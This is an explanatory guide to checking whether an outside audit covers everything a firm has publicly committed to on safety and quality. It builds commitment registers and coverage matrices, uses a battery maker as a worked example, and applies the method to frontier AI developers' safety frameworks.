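# Checking that an audit covers everything a firm has publicly committed to on safety and quality

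## What it means for an audit to cover a firm's commitments

Many firms publish promises about the safety of their products and the quality of their work, and some hire an outside auditor to check whether they keep those promises. The auditor doesn't have to check every promise. Suppose a maker of home batteries lists ten safety commitments on its website, including testing every cell it buys, letting any worker stop the production line, and reporting every battery fire to the public within thirty days. An auditor examines seven and finds no breach, and the firm then announces that it "passed its safety audit". The promise to report fires was one of the three that nobody checked, but a customer who sees only the announcement can't know that.

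Even if the auditor made no mistakes and the firm kept all seven commitments, a reader can still wrongly take a finding about those seven for a finding about the whole firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes of this sort, in which someone treats a partial unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. The paper is about AI companies, where people are tempted to read a good test result for one model as a verdict on the company behind it, but the battery customer makes the same error.

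In an audit, a commitment is a published statement by a firm that it does or will do something specific about safety or quality. The thirty-day promise qualifies, but "We care about safety" is too vague. Scope completeness is how fully the audit's scope covers the firm's published commitments. The battery maker's audit covers seven of the firm's ten commitments. This count is a crude measure, since a buyer probably cares more about the fire promise than about some of the other nine.

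### The basic terms

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of requirements. (ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies.) For example, an engineer might pull the test records for two hundred cells and compare them with the firm's testing rule. Writing down impressions from a walk round the plant would not count as an audit.

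The requirements are the audit criteria, for example "every cell passes a four-hour charge test". Hoyle, in *Defining audit criteria, scope, frequency and methods*, calls an examination without criteria a survey. A firm's own promises can serve as criteria. The 2018 guidelines allowed policies as criteria, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which replaced them in May 2026, explicitly lists policies that the organization itself has specified. The definition of an audit therefore allows an auditor to use all ten published commitments as criteria.

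The audit scope is the set of commitments, products, sites and legal entities the auditor examines, and the period the audit covers. For the battery maker, it might be "seven commitments, at the northern plant, from January to June". The period is easy to overlook. The older ISO definition, which the European Union's railway agency reproduces on its page *Audit scope*, mentions locations, organizational units, activities and processes but not the period, which ISO added in 2018.

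An audit can leave something unexamined because of an exclusion or a scope limitation. An exclusion is a commitment, product, site or period that someone deliberately leaves out before the work begins, as when the firm and the auditor agree in the contract to skip the fire-reporting promise. A scope limitation is something inside the scope that the auditor could not examine, for example because the plant manager refused to hand over the log of line stoppages or a fire destroyed it.

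Accountants who check something other than past financial results follow an international standard, ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants published as *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Under it, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence by any means has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law permits. A firm's refusal to provide a document therefore tends to show in the report. Excluding a commitment need not affect the conclusion, which covers only the seven commitments in scope. In this narrow sense, a firm with something to hide does better to exclude it from the scope early than to refuse access later.

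The standard contains some defences. An auditor may report on one part of a larger subject, but should consider whether that part will meet the needs of the report's readers and whether the firm is keeping quiet about more important activities with worse results. Before taking the job, the auditor also considers what the client wants to leave out and why, and whether the client intends to use the auditor's name inappropriately. If the client's restrictions would prevent the auditor from reaching any conclusion, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. But these checks all happen before the work starts, and outsiders usually see only the result.

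Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives the reader, and it has two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor words the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the firm kept these seven commitments in all material respects". Limited assurance is lower. The auditor performs fewer procedures, often relying more on questions to staff and less on testing controls, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the firm broke the commitments. Limited assurance can range from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. For this reason, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text requires the auditor to summarize the work and warn that the level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

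The level of assurance doesn't depend on how many commitments the auditor examined. A firm can buy reasonable assurance on one commitment or limited assurance on all ten, and one report can contain separate conclusions at different levels. An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The accountant performs listed steps and reports the findings without an opinion, for instance "we opened fifty test records and found a signature on forty-nine".

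### Four failures that look alike from outside

Suppose one of the batteries burns down a garage a year after the announcement. The newspapers report that a firm with a clean safety audit sold a dangerous product. At least four different sequences of events could lead to that headline.

In one case, the audit left out the commitment that mattered. Other batteries had already caught fire, and the firm had broken its promise to disclose such fires within thirty days, but the auditor never checked that promise. An omission can be less obvious when the audit covers a promise only in part. The auditor may have checked the cell-testing promise only at the northern plant, while the burnt battery came from the southern one, or the audit period may have ended before the firm changed its supplier.

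An auditor can also include a commitment in the audit's scope but test it poorly. For example, the auditor might read the testing procedure, talk to the manager and look at twenty records, all from the same week. Auditors have limited time, and ISO expects them to work from samples, but it also notes that the quality of the sampling affects how much confidence anyone can place in the conclusion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how a reviewer comes to pass a firm that should have failed. Auditors want to keep large clients, and some sell the same client other services. Some may also lack the information or expertise to do the job. However, an auditor with a good reputation has a reason to protect it.

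A third possibility is that someone deceived the auditor. The plant may have kept a second set of test records, or the workers on the line may have agreed to say nothing. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to ask the client for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, but the statement cannot replace other evidence, and a dishonest manager will sign it. Homewood and colleagues add a milder version, in which employees hold back because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. The less an auditor takes on trust, the further the audit can go in ruling out deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out deception on a scale that matters. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally,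 so on their account no audit of an AI company at that time could have ruled out such deception.

Finally, the firm may have kept its commitment to the letter, but the commitment was too weak to prevent the fire. It tested every cell, as promised, but only for ten minutes, and the fault shows up after an hour. The auditor examined this commitment, tested it well, was told no lies and correctly reported that the firm had kept it.

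Only the missing commitment makes the audit's scope incomplete. Adding the three neglected promises to the scope would not lengthen a ten-minute test or expose a second set of records, and a larger sample of cell tests would not reveal unreported fires. People who want to prevent the next fire need to know which of these failures occurred.

It is practical to check scope first because outsiders can often see when an audit has left out a commitment. If the firm releases the auditor's report, or at least a fair account of its scope, anyone can compare that scope with the firm's published commitments. Detecting poor testing or deception usually requires access to the auditor's files or the firm's records, and spotting a weak commitment takes technical judgement.

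### Compliance and adequacy

The ten-minute test distinguishes two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether a firm does what its own policy requires, while an adequacy review checks whether following that policy would control the risk well enough. Homewood and colleagues draw this distinction in their work on frontier AI developers, where it has become important because the companies write most of their own rules.

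A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance and include systems no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers, who have begun to write audit duties for these companies, instead use the computing power that goes into training and, for large developers, revenue. A safety framework is such a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or humans losing control of an AI system. The company typically sets thresholds of dangerous capability and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches them. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of them, Anthropic and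 the Emirati firm G42, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews.

Some commitments in a safety framework are much firmer than others, which affects how well an auditor can check them. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes final decisions on its assessments. It is hard to see how a company could breach that, since it allows both asking the experts and not asking them. They also cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, in which the company described its risk thresholds as speculative and still subject to refinement. If a threshold can move, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a model crossed it. Homewood and colleagues worry that reviewing such wording turns into box-ticking, and they recommend that companies replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a definite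 action. A reviewer can then check whether the company took that action when the condition was met.

Full coverage of weak commitments proves little about safety. Suppose one developer publishes three vague commitments and has all three audited, while another publishes ten demanding ones and has seven audited. Only the first has perfect scope completeness, but most people would consider the second safer. A company that expects outsiders to check every promise may also have a reason to make fewer or weaker ones. Anyone who uses scope completeness as a score should also read the commitments.

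Compliance reviews still matter, because even the best policy controls nothing if the firm ignores it, and an adequacy review of the text alone would not reveal that. Homewood and colleagues also point to research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, so the check may change behaviour as well as measure it. Brundage and colleagues want a broader audit, in which the auditor verifies the company's claims and also compares its practice with its stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. This would only partly test adequacy, because best practice in a young industry may itself be too weak, and they concede that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards.

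### Who relies on the report

The people who rely on an audit report want different things from it. Customers want to know whether a product is safe and their data are secure. A board of directors needs to learn where the company is breaking its own rules while there is still time to fix it. Investors and insurers need to price a risk they cannot inspect themselves. Regulators and the public want to know whether the company's public claims are true. AI developers' competitors are also an audience, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have already released.

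An auditor cannot write for all of these people equally. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, the auditor may limit the "intended users" to major stakeholders with significant and common interests when a great many people may read the report. The criteria are then complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those users' decisions. A scope that suits a lender, who cares about recalls and lawsuits, may omit the promise that matters to a family with a battery in the garage.

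## Listing everything the firm has committed to

Checking whether an audit left out a commitment requires knowing what the firm committed to. A commitments register is a numbered list of every commitment in a firm's published documents, with the source, date and exact wording of each. Because these documents are public, a customer or journalist can build the register without the firm's help. Homewood and colleagues put this step at the start of a compliance review, because a reviewer has to identify the commitments in a safety framework before making them measurable.

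The ten commitments listed on the battery maker's website are probably not all it has made, because a firm rarely makes all its promises on one page. The firm also chose what to include on that page.

### Where to look

Safety policies, quality manuals and codes of conduct are the obvious place to start, since firms write them to set rules. Product manuals, warranties and annual safety reports take longer to search, because a promise may be half a sentence in a page of description.

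Contracts contain many more commitments. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines commitments as management's declarations to customers about the performance of the firm's systems. They generally appear in written contracts, service level agreements and public statements such as privacy notices. The criteria distinguish baseline commitments, which apply to all customers, from those a firm makes to meet one customer's needs. Baseline commitments belong in the register if the firm publishes them. Those negotiated by a single customer are not public commitments, though an auditor with access to them may want to list them separately.

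A document that sets out a firm's commitments often links to others that contain more. For example, customers of IBM's cloud infrastructure accept a Cloud Services Agreement, and one paragraph of it links to a separate document, the Data Security and Privacy Principles. That document has further commitments on security incidents and physical entry to buildings, which someone who read only the agreement would miss.

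Filings with regulators and investors are worth reading even when they seem to repeat the firm's website. Lawyers tend to word filings carefully because a false statement in one can bring a penalty, so a bold promise on the website may be weaker in a filing.

Executives' public statements can also be commitments. Homewood and colleagues list press releases, social media posts and interviews among the public material a reviewer can use, along with system cards, the reports that AI developers publish about individual models. Suppose the battery maker's chief executive tells a newspaper, "We will never ship a pack that we haven't tested." The statement is public and specific, and she made it on the firm's behalf, so it goes in the register. The entry should name the speaker and the occasion, because the firm may later dismiss the remark as careless and readers will want to judge for themselves.

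Firms also sign pledges with governments, and these may not appear in the firms' own policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, counted only twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not yet published one, and anyone who searched only the published frameworks would have missed those companies' pledge.

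### One promise to a row

Suppose the battery maker's safety policy contains this sentence: "We test every cell we buy, publish the results each quarter, and will recall a batch within ten days if it fails." An auditor who treats the sentence as one commitment could check only the cell tests, find nothing wrong and tick off the whole sentence. To avoid this, the reader asks whether the firm could keep one part and break another. The firm could test the cells without publishing the results, so the sentence needs three rows.

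Laws can also put several duties in one sentence. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer could write and publish a framework and then ignore it, so an auditor needs to check each of the four duties separately.

Repeated promises need separate rows if the firm could keep one while breaking another. For example, a firm might promise on its website to report battery fires within thirty days. If its warranty uses the same words, one row with two sources is enough. If the wording in the warranty is only "promptly", each version gets its own row, because reporting a fire on the twenty-ninth day would keep the website promise but arguably break the one in the warranty.

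Splitting statements into separate commitments can go too far. American accountants face a similar problem when they decide how many separate obligations a sales contract contains. Deloitte's *5.3 Identifying Performance Obligations in a Contract* explains that a promised good or service counts as a separate obligation only if it is capable of being distinct and is also distinct within the context of the contract. By analogy, "we will pack and ship a replacement within five days" is one commitment, because packing a battery doesn't help the customer unless the firm also ships it. A firm that splits its easy promises finely can also raise its count of audited commitments without the auditor doing any more work.

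Part of the battery maker's register might look like this:

| No. | Exact wording | Source | Condition | Strength | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | "We test every cell we buy" | Safety policy, version 3 | None | Firm | From 2 January 2025 |
| 15 | "publish the results each quarter" | Safety policy, version 3 | None | Firm | From 2 January 2025 |
| 16 | "will recall a batch within ten days if it fails" | Safety policy, version 3 | A batch fails its test | Firm | From 2 January 2025 |
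| 17 | "We aim to answer safety complaints within two days" | Warranty | A complaint arrives | Effort | From 1 March 2025 |
| 18 | "We will report every battery fire to the public within thirty days" | Website | A battery catches fire | Firm | 2 January 2025 to 31 March 2026 |
| 19 | "We will report every battery fire to the public within ninety days" | Website | A battery catches fire | Firm | From 1 April 2026 |

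The recall promise in row 16 is conditional, so the reader should record what triggers the duty, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what the firm must then do. The second item is easy to forget. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. That duty depends on evaluations of Amazon's own model, and a company whose tests were late or poor might never trigger such a promise. Likewise, a battery maker that stops testing batches will have no failed tests to trigger a recall.

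If no batch fails during the audit period, the firm has neither kept nor broken its recall promise. The auditor should record "not triggered" and explain how they know that no batch failed. Exceptions, such as "unless the law forbids it", should go in the same column, because the firm may rely on them later.

### "Will", "may" and "aim to"

The reader copies the firm's words exactly and keeps any interpretation in a separate column, so that someone who disagrees can see where the two interpretations differ. Statements that use "will", "must" or the plain present tense ("we test every cell") are definite commitments.

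A firm that says it "may" do something usually hasn't committed to doing it. Anthropic's clause on asking outside experts is one example, and METR quotes a similar passage in which xAI describes procedures it "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. Including these sentences in the register would overstate the number of commitments, so they should go on a separate list, since the firm could change "may" to "will" in the next version. There are exceptions, such as "only the safety director may approve a shipment", which bars everyone else from approving one and so belongs in the register.

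Statements that a firm will "aim to", "seek to" or "strive to" do something belong on the list too, even though a firm can miss an aim without breaking its word. Contract lawyers have long worked with such promises. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, distinguishes obligations of result from obligations of best efforts in contracts for cloud services, and notes that the choice affects the burden of proof in a dispute. If a firm says "We will answer complaints within two days", one late answer breaks the promise. If it says "We aim to answer complaints within two days", the auditor looks for signs that it tried, such as staff at the complaints desk and a manager who acts when response times slip. A firm that has never measured its response times can hardly claim to have aimed at two days.

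Homewood and colleagues also count intentions among the commitments in a safety framework. The register should therefore include specific aims, marked "effort", but not vague ones such as "We strive for excellence".

Adjectives and adverbs matter as much as verbs. IBM commits to security risk assessments "at least annually", which an auditor can check against a calendar. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside audit of the platform on which the nonprofit tests AI models, METR commits to "regular" vulnerability scans without giving an interval. The reader shouldn't supply one, and should record "regular" in the register as an undefined term. This also helps the auditor, because Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies require reviewers to point out commitments that need a more exact definition.

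### Which version applied

A register compiled today lists the firm's current commitments, but an audit covers an earlier date or period. METR's auditor signed its report on 16 December 2025, but the opinion concerns the platform as of 1 August 2025, so it would not cover a commitment that METR first made in October. The accounting firm PwC signed its report on IBM's cloud infrastructure in June 2026, covering the twelve months to 30 April 2026. Only one version of each document applies on a single date, but several may apply over a year. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a policy for updates.

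Each row in the list needs the date the commitment took effect and, if it has ended, the date it ended. Many web pages carry no version number and change without notice, so the reader should save a dated copy of each page and look in a web archive for older versions.

When a firm withdraws a commitment during the audit period, the row stays in the register with an end date, and the auditor still tests the months before that date. IBM's report treats a closed site similarly, counting 51 data centres for the period and noting that one of them, in Milan, shut on 31 March 2026.

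When a firm rewords a commitment, the reader closes the old row and opens a new one, as in rows 18 and 19 of the table. This stops anyone from applying the weaker wording to earlier events, but it doesn't settle which wording applies if a deadline is still running when the wording changes. Suppose the audit runs from January to June 2026 and a battery catches fire on 10 March. Under the old wording the firm had until 9 April to report the fire, but on 1 April it gave itself ninety days. It reports the fire in May. The firm could argue that the old deadline had not yet passed when the rule changed. I think most customers would expect the promise in force on the day of the fire to apply, since that is what the firm had told them. The firm could have avoided the dispute by stating in the new version which fires it covers.

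Looking back a few months before the audit period is also useful. If a firm drops an awkward promise in December, an audit that starts in January may cover every current promise and still leave out a change that an investor would want to know about.

### Voluntary promises in existing standards

Several established standards count a firm's promises as obligations even when no law required them. An auditor can cite these standards if a manager objects to having such promises checked. For example, ISO 37301 (ISO, 2021), the standard for compliance management systems, has a clause on "compliance obligations". According to Thamer James' *ISO 37301 Understanding and Managing Compliance Obligations* (2025), these include legal requirements and commitments that the organization chooses to follow.

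ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, has the same term. DQS's *What does compliance mean* explains that it covers "legal requirements" and "other requirements", which include obligations that the organization has chosen to accept. According to DQS, ISO 27001, the standard for information security, uses the narrower phrase "legal and contractual requirements". An audit that followed this phrase closely could leave out a chief executive's promise in an interview, which is not a law and is seldom part of a contract. Because ISO revises its standards, the auditor should work from the edition that the firm has adopted.

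Under the broader wording, a firm still has to recognize that it accepted an obligation. A published promise is good evidence that it did. But the person who keeps the firm's internal list of obligations may have missed recent promises on its website, which is a reason to compare that list with an independent register.

American service firms, such as cloud providers, often commission a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accountant examines their controls over security and related matters. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) describes a rule that firms must disclose their "principal service commitments" in reports covering periods that end after 15 December 2018. Readers can then see which promises the auditor judged the controls against. Plante Moran advises firms to consider contracts, service level agreements, privacy policies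 and the law when listing these commitments.

The rule comes from AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), whose current edition combines the 2018 criteria with guidance that AICPA revised in 2022. AICPA also revised its guidance on the trust services criteria, which contain the definition of a commitment. EY (2022) reported that this revision added points of focus but did not change the criteria.

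The word "principal" gives the firm some choice over which commitments to list. METR names six security commitments but says that its commitments "include, but are not limited to" these. IBM names ten and refers readers to its customer agreement for the full set, part of which was outside the audit's scope. One of IBM's ten is "tone at the top", which few customers would know how to enforce. Both lists contain, word for word, the item "Use of encryption technologies to protect customer data both at rest and in transit". METR has about thirty staff and IBM is among the world's largest technology companies, so I suspect the wording comes from a common template rather than a search of either organization's own promises.

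An auditor doesn't have to accept the firm's selection. The institute's SOC 2 guide has a section on assessing whether the stated principal commitments are appropriate, and its contents list, reproduced by the bookseller World of Books, places that section among the preconditions for taking the job. An auditor with a register can make that assessment line by line.

### Estimating what the readers missed

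Even a careful reader will overlook some commitments, and a second reader makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose two people search all the battery maker's documents separately, following the same rules for splitting sentences. Reader A finds 48 commitments and reader B finds 40, with 32 on both lists. Together they have found 48 + 40 − 32 = 56, far more than the ten on the website.

Reader B found 32 of A's 48 commitments, which is two-thirds. If B is equally good at finding the commitments that A missed, then B's 40 are two-thirds of the total:

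total ≈ (A's count × B's count) / number in common = 48 × 40 / 32 = 60

Since the readers know of 56 commitments, they have probably missed about 4. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which biologists use to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. The numbers here are small enough for chance to matter, so even if the method's assumptions hold, the usual error formula gives a range of roughly zero to nine missed commitments.

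The main assumption is that B is equally likely to find a commitment whether or not A found it, which is seldom true. Both readers will notice a numbered promise under a bold heading, and both may miss half a sentence in a footnote. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would if the assumption held, and the estimate comes out too low.

The error can be surprisingly large. Suppose 24 of the 32 shared commitments stood under bold headings that nobody could miss. Finding these doesn't show how well the readers searched the rest of the text, so it makes sense to set them aside. That leaves A with 24 commitments and B with 16, including 8 in common. The estimate for the harder group is then 24 × 16 / 8 = 48, and adding back the 24 easy ones gives 72. The same two lists now suggest that the readers missed 16 commitments instead of 4. If both readers skipped every interview, no calculation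 from their lists can show what the chief executive promised in them.

Some mistakes push the estimate the other way. If A reads mostly contracts and B reads mostly policies, their lists will overlap very little, however careful they are. The same happens if they record the same promise in different words and fail to match the two entries, or if one of them lists sentences that aren't commitments. They should therefore read the same documents and settle doubtful entries before counting.

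Software engineers use the method in inspections, where several people separately read the same design or code and note its defects. They use the estimated number of remaining defects to help decide whether to inspect again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The paper recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Two readers are the fewest the method allows, so 60 is better read as a minimum than as a best guess, provided they have matched their lists properly.

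The readers can also check which documents contain the 24 commitments that only one of them found, 16 by A and 8 by B. If most of A's 16 come from investor filings, B probably skimmed those filings, and a third reader should start with them.

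## Tracing each commitment to a test

Once the reader has a register, she can compare it with the audit programme, the auditor's list of tests. The result depends on which list she starts from.

To find commitments the auditor left out, she has to start from the register and look for a test of each one. If she started from the programme instead, she could trace the check of cell records to the promise to test every cell, and the review of the complaints desk to the promise about complaints. Matching every test to a commitment in this way would show her that the auditor tested things the firm had actually promised, but she would miss the promise to report fires, because the programme has no test for it.

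### The direction of testing

Accountants have the same problem with company accounts, which may include a sale that never took place or leave out a bill the company owes. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, treats these as separate matters, "existence or occurrence" and "completeness". A test that catches invented sales may be useless for finding missing bills because, as the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains, an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can pick shipping documents and look for the sale that belongs to each. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can look at payments the company made later. In an audit of commitments, the auditor can similarly start from the firm's published documents and look for the test that covers each commitment.

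The direction of tracing also matters within a single test. Suppose the auditor tests the fire promise by checking the dates on the firm's list of reported fires, and finds that every report went out within thirty days. This is no evidence about fires the firm never reported, because the list leaves them out. To find those, the auditor needs a source that would include them, such as warranty claims, fire brigade records or letters from insurers. The PCAOB also expects auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it, before they use it as evidence.

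Tracing the programme back to the register is still worthwhile as a second check. It can reveal a test of a promise the firm has since withdrawn, or a test that matches a commitment in name only. For example, a test called "fire safety" may concern the extinguishers in the office.

In August 2026 the IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, opened a consultation on revising three of its standards on evidence (IAASB, 2026). *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* would put greater emphasis on the intended purpose of audit procedures. An auditor who has to state what a test is for will find it harder to present a test of reported fires as a test for unreported ones.

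### Building the coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table that matches each commitment to the test that checks it. The reader first copies the number and exact wording of each commitment from the register into the left column.

She then looks for a test that would have come out differently if the firm had broken the promise. Reading the policy on cell testing doesn't qualify, because the policy would look the same even if nobody had used the test machine all year. Some commitments need several tests, and one test may cover several commitments.

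For each test, she records which products and months it covered, where the auditor got the items, and how deep the test went. In a test of design, the auditor checks whether a procedure would keep the promise if staff followed it. In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether they did follow it. Suppose the battery maker has four products and the audit covers the year from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. A few rows might look like this:

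| No. | Commitment | Test | Starting point | Products | Months | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Test every cell | Match cells bought to test records | Supplier invoices | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | Operation |
| 15 | Publish results each quarter | Read the publishing procedure | Firm's manual | All | None | Design |
| 16 | Recall a failed batch within ten days | Compare failure and recall dates | Log of failed tests | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | Operation |
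| 17 | Aim to answer complaints within two days | Read the complaints procedure | Firm's manual | All | None | Design |
| 18 | Report fires within thirty days | None | | | | |
| 19 | Report fires within ninety days | None | | | | |

The rows for both fire promises are empty. Any reader can fill the gap in row 15 by counting the quarterly results on the firm's website.

An auditor may also plan a test and find that the records no longer exist. The reader should mark this as "could not test" and not count it as covered. The Australian auditing standards board (AUASB) requires auditors to treat a selected item as a deviation from the control if they can't test it, even by a suitable alternative. This prevents a firm from improving its results by losing records that show failures.

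The reader finds some kind of test for 44 of the 56 commitments, or 79%. The two-reader estimate suggested that four more commitments were missing. If those also had no test, the share would fall to 73%. Of the 44, the auditor tested 33 in operation and 11 only in design.

### Three ways to turn a promise into a test

An auditor can check a commitment like "We test every cell we buy" almost as written. For many others, someone first has to decide what would count as keeping them. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this for an AI developer's safety framework.

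The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The reviewer takes a sentence such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report" and marks it pass or fail, or chooses a grade such as "partially compliant". Since every grade belongs to a sentence in the framework, outsiders can easily see if a grade is missing. But the grade may depend heavily on the reviewer's interpretation. One reviewer might accept an email to two friendly professors as external feedback, while another wants a written review by people who have seen the test data. The same facts would then pass with one reviewer and fail with the other, and a reader who sees only the grade can't tell which standard the reviewer used.

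Another way is to translate the commitments into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, writes down the outcome each commitment requires and lists the controls that should produce it. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each outcome. In a hypothetical example from the paper, the outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) stays accurate after the company releases a model. The five controls are two designated monitors, an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of the threat model, and a meeting after each release.

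A reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these, which is much better than arguing about the word "accurate". But the company could have all five controls in place and still have an outdated safety case if the monitors detect problems and nobody rewrites the document. The reviewer should therefore also compare the safety case with what the company now knows about the model.

Translating commitments into controls can also drop some of them entirely. The company lists its controls before the review, and if nobody wrote one for an awkward promise, a reviewer who works from the list will miss that promise. This is the same mistake as starting from the audit programme. To avoid it, the matrix should keep each published sentence in the left column and link the controls to it.

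The remaining method is to grade the maturity of the company's processes. Homewood and colleagues present a scale with five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized". The usual target is the third level, "defined & managed". For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds, a company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, it has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At the top level, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters.

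Maturity grading suits work that is hard to reduce to a yes or no, but it can overlook a missed deadline. The battery maker could reach the third level with a well-documented recall process that staff follow every time, and still break its ten-day promise because the process takes fourteen days. Homewood and colleagues also note that maturity grading favours continuous improvement over single fixes. They conclude that it probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one level, compliance. They suggest grading the commitments as written for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious reviews.

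### What each kind of evidence can establish

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into four tiers. The battery maker's promise that any worker may stop the production line is a convenient example for comparing the tiers.

Structural sources describe how a firm intends to govern itself. They include organization charts, board minutes, public statements and signed statements from management. The auditor could learn from these that the board approved the stop-the-line rule and made the plant manager responsible for it, but not whether any worker had ever stopped the line.

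The auditor can use procedural sources, such as process documents, internal reports and approval emails, to confirm that a procedure exists and trace particular events through it. For example, the auditor might find a form for stopping the line and a signed copy from 12 March. To learn about daily practice from operational sources, the auditor interviews staff, sits in on meetings, reads message threads and follows a task from start to finish. A worker may mention that the night supervisor cuts the bonus of anyone who stops the line, which would not be in the manual.

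Technical sources come from the product and the systems around it. For an AI developer, these include evaluation results, system logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests of the model. In the battery plant, the auditor could download the log of every stop-button press, then press a button to see whether the line stops. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's account of events. But if the log shows no stoppages at night, the auditor still has to ask the night shift why.

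Interviews and visits need support from other evidence. According to the PCAOB, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works. Watching a process gives evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when an auditor is there, so a visit is unlikely to show a night supervisor cutting someone's bonus.

The most informative sources also tend to be the most sensitive. Homewood and colleagues rate organization charts as low in confidentiality and most technical sources as high, because a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. A company may therefore offer only structural sources, such as organization charts, which don't let the auditor fill the "operation" column of the matrix. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review based only on structural sources gives limited assurance of actual compliance and may not suit a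 control framework, which usually needs more detail.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use the same four tiers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors check a company on behalf of its board, and may be employees or outside contractors. They argue that auditors without operational information can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works in practice. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where operational audits found a systematic failure to follow written procedures. If a company can't give technical access even under strict security, they want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

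### Model, system and governance

An AI developer can break a commitment in several ways. Suppose it promises not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until certain safeguards work. It could fail to notice the skills, it could install safeguards that don't work, or a manager could approve the release anyway. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels that roughly match these failures.

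At the model level, the auditor checks the model's behaviour and hidden capabilities, including whether the company's tests for dangerous skills are accurate and whether its filters block harmful answers. These checks give the most direct evidence about the danger, but the evidence goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways round the filters. The checks also don't protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training.

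A system-level audit covers the technical and organizational systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. The auditor can find out whether the company would detect and contain an attempt to get past the filters, but not how often such attempts succeed. These systems change more slowly than models do, so the findings stay valid longer.

At the governance level, the auditor examines who makes decisions, what information they have and whether the board can overrule them. This level is the cheapest to audit and its findings stay valid longest, but a firm can have sound committees and still have broken technical controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them.

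The promise about hacking skills therefore needs at least three tests, one at each level. If the auditor reads only the release committee's minutes, the matrix should have a governance entry and two blanks.

Gomez and colleagues don't build their audit plan from published commitments. They start from risks, rank them by likelihood and impact, trace how each could lead to harm and look for the points where a control should stop it. For hacking misuse, they arrive at five things to audit:

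- the company's tests for dangerous skills
- the filters on the model's answers
- monitoring after release
- incident response
- the release decision

The board then approves a plan that concentrates on the largest remaining risks. This is a sensible use of limited time, and the auditor may find dangers that no published promise mentions. But the plan will leave out any promise that is not on any of these paths to harm, such as a promise to publish test results by a certain date. Anyone checking whether the company keeps its promises still needs the matrix, even if the risk-based plan is excellent.

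### How much did the audit cover?

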